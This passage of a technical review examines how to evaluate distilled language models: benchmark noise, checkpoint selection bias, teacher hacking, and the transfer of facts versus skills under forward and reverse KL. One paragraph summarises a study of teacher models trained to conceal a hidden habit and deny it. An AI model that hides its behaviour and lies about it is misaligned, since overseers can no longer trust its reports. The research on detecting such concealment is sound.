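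A developer who has only the published scores can use Wang's rule of thumb that, with one attempt per question, the paired standard error of the difference between two scores roughly equals the standard error of one score. Li and colleagues' instruction-following student lost 2.8 points on a set of 167 code problems. With one attempt per problem, the rule gives a standard error of 3.9 points, so a 2.8-point drop could easily be due to chance. A developer would need a paired comparison with many attempts per problem to show that the training had damaged the student. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired and grouped comparisons.

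### How much distilled students vary in practice

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how much scores vary when only the random seed changes. It tested nine models 20 times on each of three mathematics tests. The models had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and all were either distilled from DeepSeek-R1 or trained further from such a student.

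Hochlehnert and colleagues report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, with the most variation on AIME 2024 (30 problems) and AMC23 (40 problems). The 15 is probably a range between runs, because the standard deviation of a model's score on 30 problems can't exceed 9.1 points if it answers them independently. Even 5 points is large next to the gains that many distillation studies report. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small.

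They also retested several models that other researchers had made by giving the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 student extra reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, the improvements from recent methods all fell within the chance variation in the original student's scores.

Computer hardware also adds variation. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same model on five computing clusters, its AIME 2024 score varied by up to 8 points. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces such differences to rounding. The number of prompts processed together and the number and type of processors affect how the software rounds its calculations. Even at temperature zero, a tiny difference can change an early token, after which the rest of the reasoning diverges. If a developer moves to a new cluster halfway through a run, the earlier checkpoints need retesting.

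### Choosing less noisy tests

Scores on some benchmarks fluctuate much more than on others. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) studied this in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of general text. It defines a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of the scores over a run's last few checkpoints, divided by the average score. For 1-billion-parameter models, scores on the science test ARC Challenge spanned 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints. The signal is the largest gap between any two models in a comparison group, also divided by the average.

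For each benchmark, they then measured how often the training data that produced the better of two small models also produced the better large model. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted this well, but their ratio accounted for 63% of the variation between benchmarks. In distillation, the natural measure of signal is the teacher's lead over the starting student. If that lead is 2 points and the score varies by 1.7 points from checkpoint to checkpoint, the benchmark can't guide training, even if its questions are relevant.

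Heineman and colleagues averaged scores over the final checkpoints, which raised the share of correct decisions from 68.9% to 71.3% on the average of all 30 benchmarks. They also improved decisions based on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by keeping only the 16 subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios.

The largest improvement came from scoring the model by the probability it gives to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length, instead of marking its answers right or wrong. On one set of mathematics problems, this raised the signal-to-noise ratio from about 2 to almost 90 and the share of correct decisions from 51% to 90%, partly because the small models solved hardly any of the problems, so their right-or-wrong scores contained little information. The measure is riskier in distillation because it tests how well the student predicts someone else's answer, which can improve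 while the student's own reasoning gets worse.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, choose different questions for each checkpoint. A question that a student almost always gets right, or almost always gets wrong, reveals little about whether it has improved. They model the chance that a model of ability $\theta$ answers question $j$ correctly as

$$P_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta-b_j)}},$$

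where $b_j$ is the question's difficulty and $a_j$ describes how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. They estimate both numbers from the past results of 102 other models. During a test, the software picks the question with the highest value of $a_j^2P_j(1-P_j)$ for the current estimate of $\theta$, updates the estimate after the answer and picks again. A question that the student has an even chance of solving is worth about five that it would solve 95% of the time.

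The experiments covered six pretraining runs and six benchmarks. To measure fluctuation, the researchers added up all the rises and falls along a curve and divided the total by the net change from start to finish. The result was 19.8 with 100 random questions per checkpoint and 6.1 with 100 chosen questions. The ability estimate with random questions gave 17.8, so most of the improvement came from choosing the questions.

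In the last 30% of OLMo2-7B's pretraining, its accuracy on 500 random questions from HellaSwag, a common-sense test, looked flat, but the method's ability estimate kept rising to the end. A developer watching only the accuracy might have stopped training too early.

This approach rules out a simple paired comparison, because different checkpoints answer different questions. The results are comparable only if the estimated difficulties hold for the student. Hofmann and colleagues excluded post-trained models from the data they used for those estimates. A distilled student with an unusual mixture of strengths may do poorly on questions estimated to be easy, so the developer should first check the estimates on students of the same kind.

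### Keeping the best of many checkpoints

If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the best score will be about 3 points too high on average. This is because the highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and $1.54 \times 2 = 3.1$. The excess grows slowly with the number of checkpoints, reaching 4.5 points with 50. If some checkpoints really are better than others, the bias is smaller, because the top score is less likely to be due to luck.

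Only error that is independent between checkpoints inflates the best one's score. If all ten checkpoints take the same test, an easy set of questions raises all their scores, so the differences due to luck are mostly prediction noise. On the 30-problem contest at 70% accuracy, prediction noise is 5.9 points with one attempt per problem, and the best of ten equal checkpoints would score about 9 points too high. With 16 attempts per problem, the excess falls to about 2 points.

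*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) shows how to check whether this bias explains a result. The researchers distilled 14 teachers, each with a hidden habit that it had learned to deny, and measured how often the students admitted to the habit. They reported each student's highest rate among 35 checkpoints but tested each teacher only once. To give the teachers the same advantage, they resampled each teacher's answers to simulate 35 tests of an unchanged model and took the highest result. With the most direct form of questioning, this raised the teachers' average from 21.8% to 26.3%. The students' average was 64.7%, so luck explains only a small part of the difference.

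Anyone who picks a checkpoint by its score can also evaluate it again. New attempts at the same questions remove the bias from lucky answers. Held-out questions also remove any advantage the checkpoint had because the original questions happened to suit it.

### Early curves that point the wrong way

A change much larger than the noise can still be a poor predictor of the final result. In a separate experiment, Prasanna and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on mathematics solutions and chat responses from a smaller Qwen3 model that was better at mathematics. The student's accuracy on olympiad problems started at 0.40, fell to between 0.15 and 0.25 within ten steps, and returned to its starting level only around steps 30 to 55. By step 1,000 it had reached 0.765 in the standard run. A developer who tested at steps 10 and 20 might have stopped the run before accuracy recovered and nearly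 doubled from its starting level.

The dip appeared in every version of the experiment, so it wasn't a chance result. Prasanna and colleagues noticed that it coincided with much longer answers, and they suggest that the student adopted the teacher's long, self-correcting style of reasoning before it could reason that way reliably. At some of these checkpoints, up to 16% of the answers hit the length limit, but that doesn't explain the dip, because most of the answers that finished were also wrong.

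Part of the later rise did not come from better mathematics either. The starting student left out the required answer tags on 19% of problems. When the researchers accepted answers in other formats, the total gain shrank from 0.36 to 0.31, so about 15% of the apparent gain came from learning the format.

An early fall doesn't always reverse. Hong and colleagues' small Qwen student also began writing longer answers, and it was still much worse after 100 steps. A plausible reason is that it trained on its own increasingly incoherent answers, while Prasanna and colleagues' student trained on its teacher's complete solutions and so kept getting examples of sound long reasoning. Reading some of the finished answers at each checkpoint, and tracking accuracy and length separately, should help to distinguish a collapse from a difficult transition, including one in which the student temporarily loses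 the ability to end its answers.

Early gains can mislead too, especially when a developer is choosing between teachers. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with four teachers. Two were ordinary Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The other two were the same models after extra reinforcement learning, which made both stronger than either ordinary model.

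| Teacher, weakest to strongest | What happened to the student |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Fast early gains, then a plateau |
| Qwen3-4B | Fast early gains, then a plateau |
| Qwen3-1.7B with reinforcement learning | A late surge to the highest final accuracy |
| Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning | Almost no progress, with about 2% on AIME 2025 throughout |

After a few dozen steps, the two weakest teachers would have looked like the best choices. The strongest was the worst of all.

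To explain this, the researchers tested whether the teacher's token scores are higher for the student's correct answers than for its wrong ones. They averaged the score, $\log q(y_t) - \log p(y_t)$, over the tokens in each rollout, then subtracted the average for wrong rollouts from the average for correct ones. If correct rollouts average −0.2 and wrong ones −0.5, the difference is 0.3, and training pushes the student towards correct answers.

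The difference stayed near zero for the two weakest teachers. For the strongest teacher it stayed negative, which means that teacher was favouring the student's wrong answers. For the teacher that produced the best student, it began negative and later rose above zero. The measure is easy to add to the monitoring suite because it needs only rollouts that the developer can mark as right or wrong. Its direction over time is more informative than its first value, since rejecting teachers that started negative would have ruled out the best one. But the evidence comes from four teachers and one student.

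An apparent plateau can also hide slow improvement. In Thinking Machines Lab's off-policy experiment, the student's score on AIME 2024 rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of training prompts doubled. It reached 60% after 400,000 prompts, and Thinking Machines Lab estimated that it would reach 70% at about 2 million, a gain of only about 4 points per doubling. On a 30-problem test with one attempt per problem, progress that slow looks the same as none. Plotting the score against the logarithm of the number of prompts makes the trend easier to see. A student trained with reverse KL may also level off because it never produces the facts it doesn't know.

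### When the student matches the teacher better but gets worse

Even a precise measurement of how well the student imitates its teacher can mislead us about the student's quality. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) defines teacher hacking as training that moves the student closer to the teacher but further from the correct behaviour, which the teacher only approximates.

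A student can get closer to its teacher while moving away from the ideal. Suppose that summaries should ideally mention a date 50% of the time, the teacher mentions one 60% of the time, and the student starts at 20%. As the student rises from 20% to 50%, it gets closer to both the teacher and the ideal. From 50% to 60%, it still gets closer to the teacher but moves away from the ideal. Li and colleagues' mathematics student had a similar problem with code, where its teacher was worse than the student had been at the start.

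Developers normally can't measure a student's distance from the ideal, because they don't have the ideal's exact probabilities. Tiapkin and colleagues solved this by using a third model, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL, as the standard of correctness, or oracle. They first trained both teacher and student on a limited number of the oracle's responses, then distilled the teacher into the student with many more prompts. In the main experiment, on summarising news articles, the teacher had 800 million parameters and the student 250 million. On prompts outside the training data, they measured the student's distance from the teacher, which any developer can do, and its distance from the oracle, which is possible only in this artificial setting.

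The student trained for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, on a fixed set of teacher responses. Its distance from the teacher kept falling, but its distance from the oracle fell and then rose, so a plot of one against the other formed a U. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which the student would also have become worse at matching the teacher on new prompts.

The researchers found a warning sign of teacher hacking that doesn't need an oracle. When the teacher or the student generated new responses for every epoch, the distance $d$ from the teacher followed a power law, $d \approx Ct^{-\alpha}$, where $t$ is training time and $C$ and $\alpha$ are constants. This is a straight line on a log-log plot. With the fixed responses, the curve bent away from the line at around the time teacher hacking appeared.

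The sign isn't fully reliable. In another of their experiments, they kept the number of responses the same but took them from half or a fifth as many prompts. The student ended up further from the oracle, but the training loss and the distance from the teacher hardly changed, so a developer who watched only the match with the teacher would have missed the extra damage.

Generating new responses during training prevented teacher hacking, whether the teacher or the student wrote them. Stopping after one to three epochs also avoided it. When generating new responses was too expensive, using more varied prompts or collecting several responses per prompt in advance reduced the harm. The models were small and of an older design, and the oracle was a language model, so the number of safe epochs may differ for a current student.

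Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" in the sense that a low value always means a high probability of behaviour that is desirable "from the teacher model's point of view". This is compatible with these results, because teacher hacking involves the teacher's mistakes. A student can't achieve a low reverse KL by writing things to which the teacher assigns low probability, but it can by copying a wrong answer to which the teacher assigns high probability. Only a test marked against correct answers can reveal such mistakes. Tiapkin and colleagues do not show that on-policy distillation with reverse KL is unsafe, since their main experiments used forward KL and the problem disappeared when the student wrote the training responses.

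The way a developer averages the KL can also weaken the guarantee. Wang and colleagues describe on-policy runs in which the teacher's average score per token kept rising while the student's accuracy collapsed. One cause was padding. If a wrong answer has 500 tokens with an average score of −0.4, its total score is −200. Adding 1,500 filler tokens with scores near zero raises the average to about −0.1 but leaves the total, and therefore the KL for the whole response, about the same. Many training programs display the average per token, so the student appears to be improving.

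## Skills and facts: which transfers and why

A student that scores higher after distillation may have learned new facts, or it may have become better at using facts it already had. Most benchmarks measure both together. For example, to name the river that flows through a country's capital, a model has to know the capital, know its river and look them up in that order. A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model lacked a fact or failed to use the facts it had. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) separated facts from reasoning with an artificial task and found that on-policy distillation with reverse KL transferred reasoning well and facts poorly.

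### Random tables and branching trees

The facts in this task are 25 tables of random digits. Each table has 100 entries, one for every pair of digits, and because the entries are random, the model can't work out one from the others. A question gives two four-digit numbers and the name of a table, and the model looks up each pair of digits in the same position. With table 1, the numbers 1234 and 5678 give 8495, because the entry for 1 and 5 is 8, the entry for 2 and 6 is 4, and so on. The table isn't in the prompt, so the model must have memorised it. A random guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right.

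The skill is doing several lookups in the right order. In a chain, the model combines $a$ with $b$, then the result with $c$, then that result with $d$. In a tree, it combines $a$ with $b$, then $c$ with $d$, and finally the two results, so it has to return to the first result after working out the second. The chains and trees in the tests each have seven lookups, and the model writes out every step before its answer. Seven lookups can form 429 shapes. Tang and Yang used 64 of them in both teacher training and distillation, another 64 in teacher training only, and kept 128 out of both.

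The starting student learned 20 of the tables through single lookups and chains. It could then solve chains, but it solved almost no trees and knew nothing about the other five tables. Tang and Yang made four teachers from it:

- The fact teacher also learned the five held-out tables.
- The skill teacher also learned trees, using only the 20 original tables.
- The combined teacher learned both.
- The control teacher was the starting student itself, unchanged.

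They then distilled each teacher into a fresh copy of the starting student, with 20,000 prompts per run, and repeated the experiment with four models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters. The teachers had learned what they were meant to pass on. With Qwen3-4B, the fact teacher scored 100% on the held-out tables and 0.6% on unseen trees, while the skill teacher scored 0% on the tables and 100% on the trees.

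### What the students learned

Averaged over the four models, students of the skill teacher solved 79.10% of trees with unseen shapes, compared with 0.72% for students of the control teacher. The skill teacher's students did about as well (80.96%) on shapes that only their teacher had practised. Their own training included neither group of shapes, so they had learned a general way of working through trees.

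Students of the fact teacher answered only 13.12% of single lookups in the held-out tables, compared with 0.03% for the control. They solved 0.54% of chains in which every step used a held-out table. With 32 attempts per question, they did little better, solving 15.74% of the single lookups and 2.58% of the chains at least once, while students of the skill teacher solved 88.11% of the unseen trees. Students of the combined teacher also did much better on unseen trees than on held-out tables.

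The scoring makes the result for facts look somewhat worse than it is, because an answer counts only if all four digits are right. Qwen3-4B scored 10.95% on single lookups. If its errors fell evenly and independently across the digits, it got about 58% of individual digits right, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. In one example, it wrote 0135 where the answer was 8135. So the student had probably learned part of each table, but not enough to use it. Errors also compound in chains, so even a student that gets 90% of its lookups right would complete only 48% of seven-step chains without a mistake.

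The training curves showed the same split as the final scores. With the skill teacher, the share of correct rollouts rose from near zero to above 95% in all four models, and reverse KL fell towards zero. With the fact teacher, the share never went much above 30%, and reverse KL levelled off above zero. Most of the remaining mismatch was at digits that depended on a held-out table, where the teacher was confident and the student spread its probability over several candidates. When a training loss levels off, checking which tokens account for the remaining loss can therefore help explain why. If they are mostly names, dates and numbers, missing facts are a likely cause.

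The loss can be near zero even when distillation has failed, as with Hong and colleagues' incoherent Qwen student. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) describes a more extreme case with forward KL, in which the teacher's and student's predictions matched because both were spread over roughly 163,000 tokens.

Tang and Yang also found that, in Qwen3-4B, learning facts mostly changed the last layers, while learning trees mostly changed the early and middle ones. The two sets of changes pointed in almost perpendicular directions, which they take as a sign that facts and skills don't compete for the same parameters. This is weak evidence, because unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

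### Why reverse KL is slow to teach facts

*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* points out that a developer can choose the direction of the KL separately from whether the teacher or the student writes the training text. Tang and Yang tried all four combinations on two models. The table shows accuracy for three of these combinations on single lookups in the held-out tables.

| Student | Reverse KL, student's text | Forward KL, student's text | Forward KL, teacher's text |
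|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.95% | 54.10% | 54.05% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 32.95% | 94.10% | 93.00% |

Changing to forward KL raised accuracy by 43 points for Qwen3-4B and 61 points for Gemma. Once the loss was forward KL, it hardly mattered who wrote the text.

For trees, by contrast, who wrote the training text mattered more than the direction of the KL. When trained on its own text, Qwen3-4B solved 76.8% of unseen trees under reverse KL and 76.4% under forward KL. Training on its own text instead of the teacher's raised the geometric average probability it gave to a complete correct solution from 19% to 29% under reverse KL and from 23% to 45% under forward KL (converted from figures in bits). Accuracy improved in three of the four comparisons across the two models.

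The explanation for facts is the one from the two-token example: reverse KL's push on a token shrinks along with the student's own probability of it. For a full vocabulary, take the student's score for token $a$ before the probabilities are normalised. With $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p$ for the student's, the two losses push that score up with force

$$\text{Forward: } q(a)-p(a) \qquad\quad \text{Reverse: } p(a)\left[\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)-\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}\right].$$

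Suppose the teacher gives a probability of 0.991 to the right digit and 0.001 to each of the nine wrong digits. The table shows the force on the right digit for three students.

| Student's probability of the right digit | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, with all ten digits equally likely | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| 0.01, with 0.91 on one wrong digit | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| 0.001, with 0.991 on one wrong digit | 0.99 | 0.014 |

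When a student spreads its probability roughly evenly over ten digits, either loss gives a strong gradient toward the correct one. The gradient from reverse KL becomes weak when the student puts most of its probability on a wrong digit. Ordinary facts are harder because the first token of an unfamiliar name is one option among a whole vocabulary, so even a student with no strong preference may give it a tiny probability.

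Skills avoid much of this difficulty, probably because every tree uses the same rule. The five held-out tables contain 500 unrelated entries, and learning one entry doesn't help the student learn another.

In *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026) tested this explanation by varying how hard the facts were to guess. They wrote a document listing 64 keys, each with a random code, and trained a student model to recall the codes without seeing the document. The teacher was the same model with the document in its prompt. Codes from a larger alphabet are harder to guess, so the student initially gives each correct symbol a lower probability. As the alphabet grew, students trained with reverse KL learned fewer of the codes, whether the teacher or the student wrote the training text, while students trained with forward KL still learned nearly all of them.

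Reverse KL can work here, but it is slow. On one of the easier sets of codes, both forward-KL students finished learning within 100 steps, while both reverse-KL students were still improving at step 400.

Cho and colleagues also show that it matters who writes the text when facts are long. Suppose the code is ABCD and the student begins with X. Everything it writes next follows X, so it gets no practice at continuing from A, AB or ABC until it has corrected the first letter. Text from the teacher gives practice at all four positions at once. With forward KL on the student's own text, recall collapsed for codes longer than a few dozen tokens, but it stayed high with the teacher's text. Tang and Yang's facts were only four digits long, which may be why they saw no difference.

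### Losses that combine both directions

If forward KL is better for facts and reverse KL has advantages elsewhere, combining them might help. Tang and Yang tried three combinations on Qwen3-4B, all with the student's own text.

| Loss | Held-out facts, from the fact teacher | Unseen trees, from the skill teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 10.9% | 76.8% |
| Forward KL | 54.1% | 76.4% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 9.1% | 70.6% |
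| EOPD | 13.7% | 78.7% |
| ToDi | 64.3% | 86.4% |

The results vary widely because the losses apply forward KL in different places. ToDi, which Jung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ToDi*, introduced, chooses the mixture separately for every token in the vocabulary. Forward KL gets the weight

$$\alpha = \frac{q(a)}{q(a)+p(a)}$$

and reverse KL gets the rest. If the teacher gives a token 0.99 and the student gives it 0.001, forward KL has almost all the weight and pushes the token up. If the student gives a token far more probability than the teacher does, reverse KL has most of the weight and pushes it down.

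*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) presents EOPD, which adds forward KL only where the teacher is uncertain, measured as entropy above 0.8. Jin and colleagues designed it to preserve variety in mathematical reasoning, where several next steps may be good. A teacher that knows a fact is confident, so its entropy is low (0.07 in the ten-digit example). EOPD therefore uses only reverse KL at the tokens where the student needs to learn the fact.

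The Jensen–Shannon loss compares the student's and teacher's probabilities with the average of the two. It treats the models symmetrically, but its gradient for a token still shrinks as the student's probability for that token falls. This is consistent with the student trained with this loss scoring low on facts.

ToDi beats forward KL by about 10 points on both tests. Each test has 2,000 questions, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the gap. But Tang and Yang trained only one model with each loss, using one random seed, so another run could give a different gap. The choice of loss made much less difference on ordinary instruction following. When Jung and colleagues distilled a 7-billion-parameter Llama model into a 1.1-billion-parameter one, the average word overlap with reference answers was 24.83 with ToDi, 24.09 with reverse KL and 24.00 with forward KL. A developer who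 compared the losses only on instruction following could easily miss a large difference in factual recall.

Cho and colleagues' own method also mixes forward and reverse KL and lets the teacher write some of the tokens. It applies both changes most strongly where the teacher and student disagree most. In a test with biomedical articles, this approach used an average weight of only 2 to 3% but scored about the same as applying a constant 25% everywhere. Most of what the student failed to learn with reverse KL was therefore concentrated in a small share of the tokens.

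### Recent facts and competition mathematics

Random tables are a clean test of memory, but they are unlike most facts people want a model to know. Tang and Yang therefore ran a second experiment with a Qwen3-4B student, using 201 competition mathematics problems and 809 questions about facts from 2026. They trained a knowledge teacher on the factual questions and a reasoning teacher on worked mathematics solutions, then distilled each into the student with reverse KL on text the student generated.

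| Model | Recent facts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting student | 11.25% | 17.41% |
| Knowledge teacher | 84.55% | 13.93% |
| Student of the knowledge teacher | 9.64% | 19.40% |
| Reasoning teacher | 12.24% | 43.78% |
| Student of the reasoning teacher | 10.75% | 23.88% |

The reasoning teacher's student closed 25% of the gap in mathematics, but the knowledge teacher's student closed none of the gap in facts, even though it trained on the test questions. That student's score fell slightly, which could easily be due to chance.

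The evidence for the gain is weaker in mathematics than in the artificial task. The gain in mathematics is 13 more problems out of 201, or about 2.3 standard errors by Wang's rule of thumb. The knowledge teacher's student also solved four more problems than before, although its teacher was worse at mathematics than the starting student. Some of the gain may therefore come from distillation in general rather than from the reasoning teacher's abilities. The experiment did not include a control run with an unchanged copy of the starting student as the teacher, which would have helped to check this.

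The two halves of the experiment also aren't measured in the same way. The student was tested on new mathematics problems, separate from its distillation prompts. But the knowledge teacher scored 84.55% on the same 809 questions it was trained on, so it may have memorised answers to particular wordings without being able to use the facts elsewhere. Distillation might work differently with a teacher that has learned the facts more thoroughly. Because the experiment used only one student model and one loss, it can't show whether forward KL would have made the facts transfer, as it did with the tables.

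### When the teacher has the facts in front of it

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues appear to have found the opposite in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026). They taught a model new facts through self-distillation fine-tuning, which trains the student on its own rollouts. The teacher is a version of the student with extra material in its prompt. For a question about a natural disaster in 2025, the teacher's prompt included the Wikipedia article and a worked answer, while the student's contained only the question.

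Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct couldn't answer any of the questions. Afterwards it got every detail right on 89% of them, compared with 80% for a model trained directly on the written answers and 91% for a model that had the correct article in its prompt. It also scored 98% on indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid that year, compared with 80% for direct training, so it had evidently learned facts that it could use in more than one way.

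The most important difference from Tang and Yang's main experiment is the loss. Shenfeld and colleagues derive their method with reverse KL but report that forward KL worked best in practice. Their success therefore agrees with Tang and Yang's finding that students can learn facts from their own rollouts when the loss is forward KL.

Shenfeld and colleagues also trained all the model's parameters, while Tang and Yang trained a small set of added ones. Shenfeld and colleagues' teacher was a running average of the student, so it improved during training, while Tang and Yang's teachers stayed fixed. Shenfeld and colleagues also had a language model judge the answers, which is more forgiving than requiring an exact match.

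Having the facts in the teacher's prompt does not by itself explain the success, because Cho and colleagues' teachers had them too and reverse KL was still slow. The researchers repeated the comparison on real biomedical articles with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model scored 0.151 without the article and 0.748 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1 where a higher score means the right answer came nearer the top of a list.

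| Who wrote the training text | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.324 (29% of the gap closed) | 0.450 (50%) |
| Teacher | 0.310 (27%) | 0.464 (52%) |

The teacher's prompt affects how much the student learns. When Shenfeld and colleagues gave the teacher only the article, without the worked answer, the student's score dropped from 89% to 75%.

*Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used the same disaster questions with a smaller Qwen3 model and forward KL throughout. Training on the student's text gave higher final accuracy, but training on the teacher's text reached 78% with about a fifth as many tokens.

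They traced the slow start to the teacher's signal fading as the student's response gets longer. A student that hasn't learned who is on a company's marketing team may begin with a generic description of what marketing teams do. After that, the teacher's predictions mostly match the generic words that follow, even though the team members' names are in its prompt. On a set of chemistry questions, the mismatch between teacher and student was 17 times smaller beyond token 512 than at tokens 5 to 8. Talaei and colleagues got close to the best final accuracy with 38 to 69% fewer tokens by having the teacher write a token wherever the two models' predictions differed strongly.

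### What forward KL costs, and what it can't fix

In the mathematics comparisons described earlier, students trained with forward KL had lower single-attempt accuracy than those trained with reverse KL. Forward KL also tends to make a student's output more random. In *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026), forward KL lowered accuracy on competition problems, especially when the student generated the training text, while reverse KL raised it slightly. The tests sampled at temperature 1, at which a more random student is more likely to sample a wrong token somewhere in a long solution. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from sampling rather than weaker mathematical ability. Testing the same checkpoint at a lower temperature would help distinguish the two.

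Forward KL also cannot transfer a fact when the teacher's prediction of it is uncertain. The teachers in the table experiment had learned every entry, but real teachers haven't learned every fact. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter student on curated text after its initial training. They compared distillation with ordinary training on the same text, in which the target is the next token. The scores with a 7-billion-parameter teacher were as follows:

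| Training | GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | TriviaQA (factual questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 40.4 | 56.7 |
| With forward KL | 57.8 | 53.9 |
| With reverse KL | 62.1 | 53.1 |

Distillation with either direction of KL made the student much better at word problems and somewhat worse at recalling facts than ordinary training did. He and colleagues explain the weaker recall by looking at which facts the student still had to learn. The student already knew 67% of the facts in the fifth where the teacher was most confident, but only 5% in the fifth where the teacher was least confident. The teacher therefore gave vague guidance on most of the facts the student had left to learn. In the least confident fifth, distillation pushed the right token up only about half as strongly as ordinary training would have. For such facts, the original text is a better source than the teacher,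 whichever direction of KL the developer uses.

### Testing recall and reasoning separately

A developer can build two tests to find out whether a student has gained skills or facts. The recall test should consist of questions that each need one fact that the teacher knows and the starting student doesn't, such as an event after the student's training cutoff. Some questions should use wordings that don't appear in the distillation prompts, and some should be indirect, like those about international aid, because a student may learn an answer without being able to use it elsewhere.

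The reasoning test should need several steps but only facts the starting student already knows. The developer can check this beforehand by asking the student for each fact separately. The problems should also have structures that weren't in the distillation prompts. Otherwise the student could pass by repeating a familiar sequence of steps.

When a student fails a problem that needs both a skill and facts, its written steps often show why. In Tang and Yang's examples, a student that lacked the facts followed the correct order but wrote wrong numbers, so its work looked sound at a glance. A student that lacked the skill recalled every entry correctly but worked through the tree from left to right as if it were a chain. If the steps don't make the cause clear, the developer can put the facts the problem needs in the prompt. If the student then succeeds, it was probably failing at recall.

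Both tests need a control run, because scores can rise for reasons unrelated to the teacher's abilities. Tang and Yang cite work by Ding and Zhang, who matched the reasoning gains of on-policy distillation without a teacher by making the student's least likely tokens even less likely. The simplest control uses the same prompts and settings as the real run, but with a teacher that has no skills or facts the student lacks, such as a frozen copy of the starting student.

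A frozen copy is a limited control, however. It agrees perfectly with the student at the start, so training has almost nothing to change. In Qwen3-4B, the control runs changed the parameters by only about a quarter as much as the skill run did. These runs can reveal drift caused by the training procedure, but not gains that would come from imitating any different model. To detect those gains, the developer also needs a teacher with unrelated extra training, such as Tang and Yang's fact teacher. Its student solved only 0.7% of the tree problems, so learning from a different teacher was not enough on its own to produce the skill.

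## Solving a problem, reaching it in many tries, and stopping

A student can fail an attempt at a mathematics problem by giving a wrong answer or by never giving one. A pass rate does not distinguish between these failures. *Solving Without Stopping* tracked them separately and found that small students got better at solving problems but, in thinking mode, often no longer finished their reasoning. In the two smallest students, these changes largely cancelled out, so the score moved little.

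### What one pass rate combines

The teacher was Qwen3-8B, and the students had 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters. In thinking mode, each student first learned the format from either 5,878 short worked solutions from an outside collection or 1,524 of the teacher's own, which were about three times as long. The student then trained on its own rollouts for 142 steps, with at most 7,168 tokens per response. For comparison, other students went straight from pretraining to distillation in non-thinking mode.

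A marked answer is a value that the student presents as its answer, for example by putting it in a box or on a line that begins "Answer:". The main score is lenient: a rollout counts as correct if any marked answer in it is correct, even if the student never finished. Within one benchmark, this means that

$$p@1 = (\text{share of rollouts with a marked answer}) \times (\text{accuracy of those rollouts}).$$

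The table splits the AMC23 scores in this way for the students that began with the outside solutions.

| Student | Rollouts with a marked answer | Accuracy of those rollouts | p@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B before distillation | 76% | 72% | 55% |
| 4B after | 77% | 95% | 73% |
| 1.7B before | 61% | 49% | 30% |
| 1.7B after | 46% | 79% | 36% |
| 0.6B before | 67% | 26% | 17% |
| 0.6B after | 36% | 60% | 21% |

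When the 0.6B student gave an answer, it was right more than twice as often as before. But it answered only about half as often, so its p@1 rose by just four points.

Some of the rise in accuracy comes from selection, because a student that answers less often may be answering mainly the easier problems. But accuracy also rose on the problems that the student answered both before and after distillation. Averaged over three tests, the gain on these problems was 19.0 points for the 4B student, 10.6 for the 1.7B and 11.5 for the 0.6B.

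Stopping largely determines the share of rollouts with an answer, though it isn't a separate factor in the formula. After distillation, every rollout without a marked answer had reached the length limit.

### Gains on problems the students could sometimes solve

In thinking mode, the students that began with the outside solutions ended with 76%, 46% and 34% of the teacher's p@1. To see whether distillation had taught students to solve new problems, the researchers compared each student's p@1 after distillation with its p@n before, the share of problems it solved at least once in n attempts. They used 48 attempts per problem on AIME 2026 and AMC23, and 32 on a set of 200 school-level word problems from GSM8K. Three sizes, three tests and three kinds of training gave 27 comparisons. In all 27, the student's p@1 after distillation was lower than its p@n before.

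This ceiling is less restrictive than it sounds. In nine of the 27 comparisons, the teacher's p@1 was also below the starting student's p@n, so even a perfect copy of the teacher would have stayed under the ceiling. In another four, the gap could be due to chance.

Looking at which problems improved gives better evidence. Problems that the starting student had never solved accounted for at most an eighth of the gain in p@1. The 4B student in thinking mode had 25 such problems, and after distillation it solved them in only 4.6% of attempts. On problems it had solved less than half the time before distillation, its success rate rose from 20% to 50%. One attempt by the distilled 4B student was about as likely to succeed as the best of four attempts by the starting student. For the two smaller students, one attempt after distillation was as likely to succeed as the best of two before it.

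The 1.7B student solved 3 problems it had never solved before but no longer solved 11 others. The 0.6B student gained 9 and lost 22.

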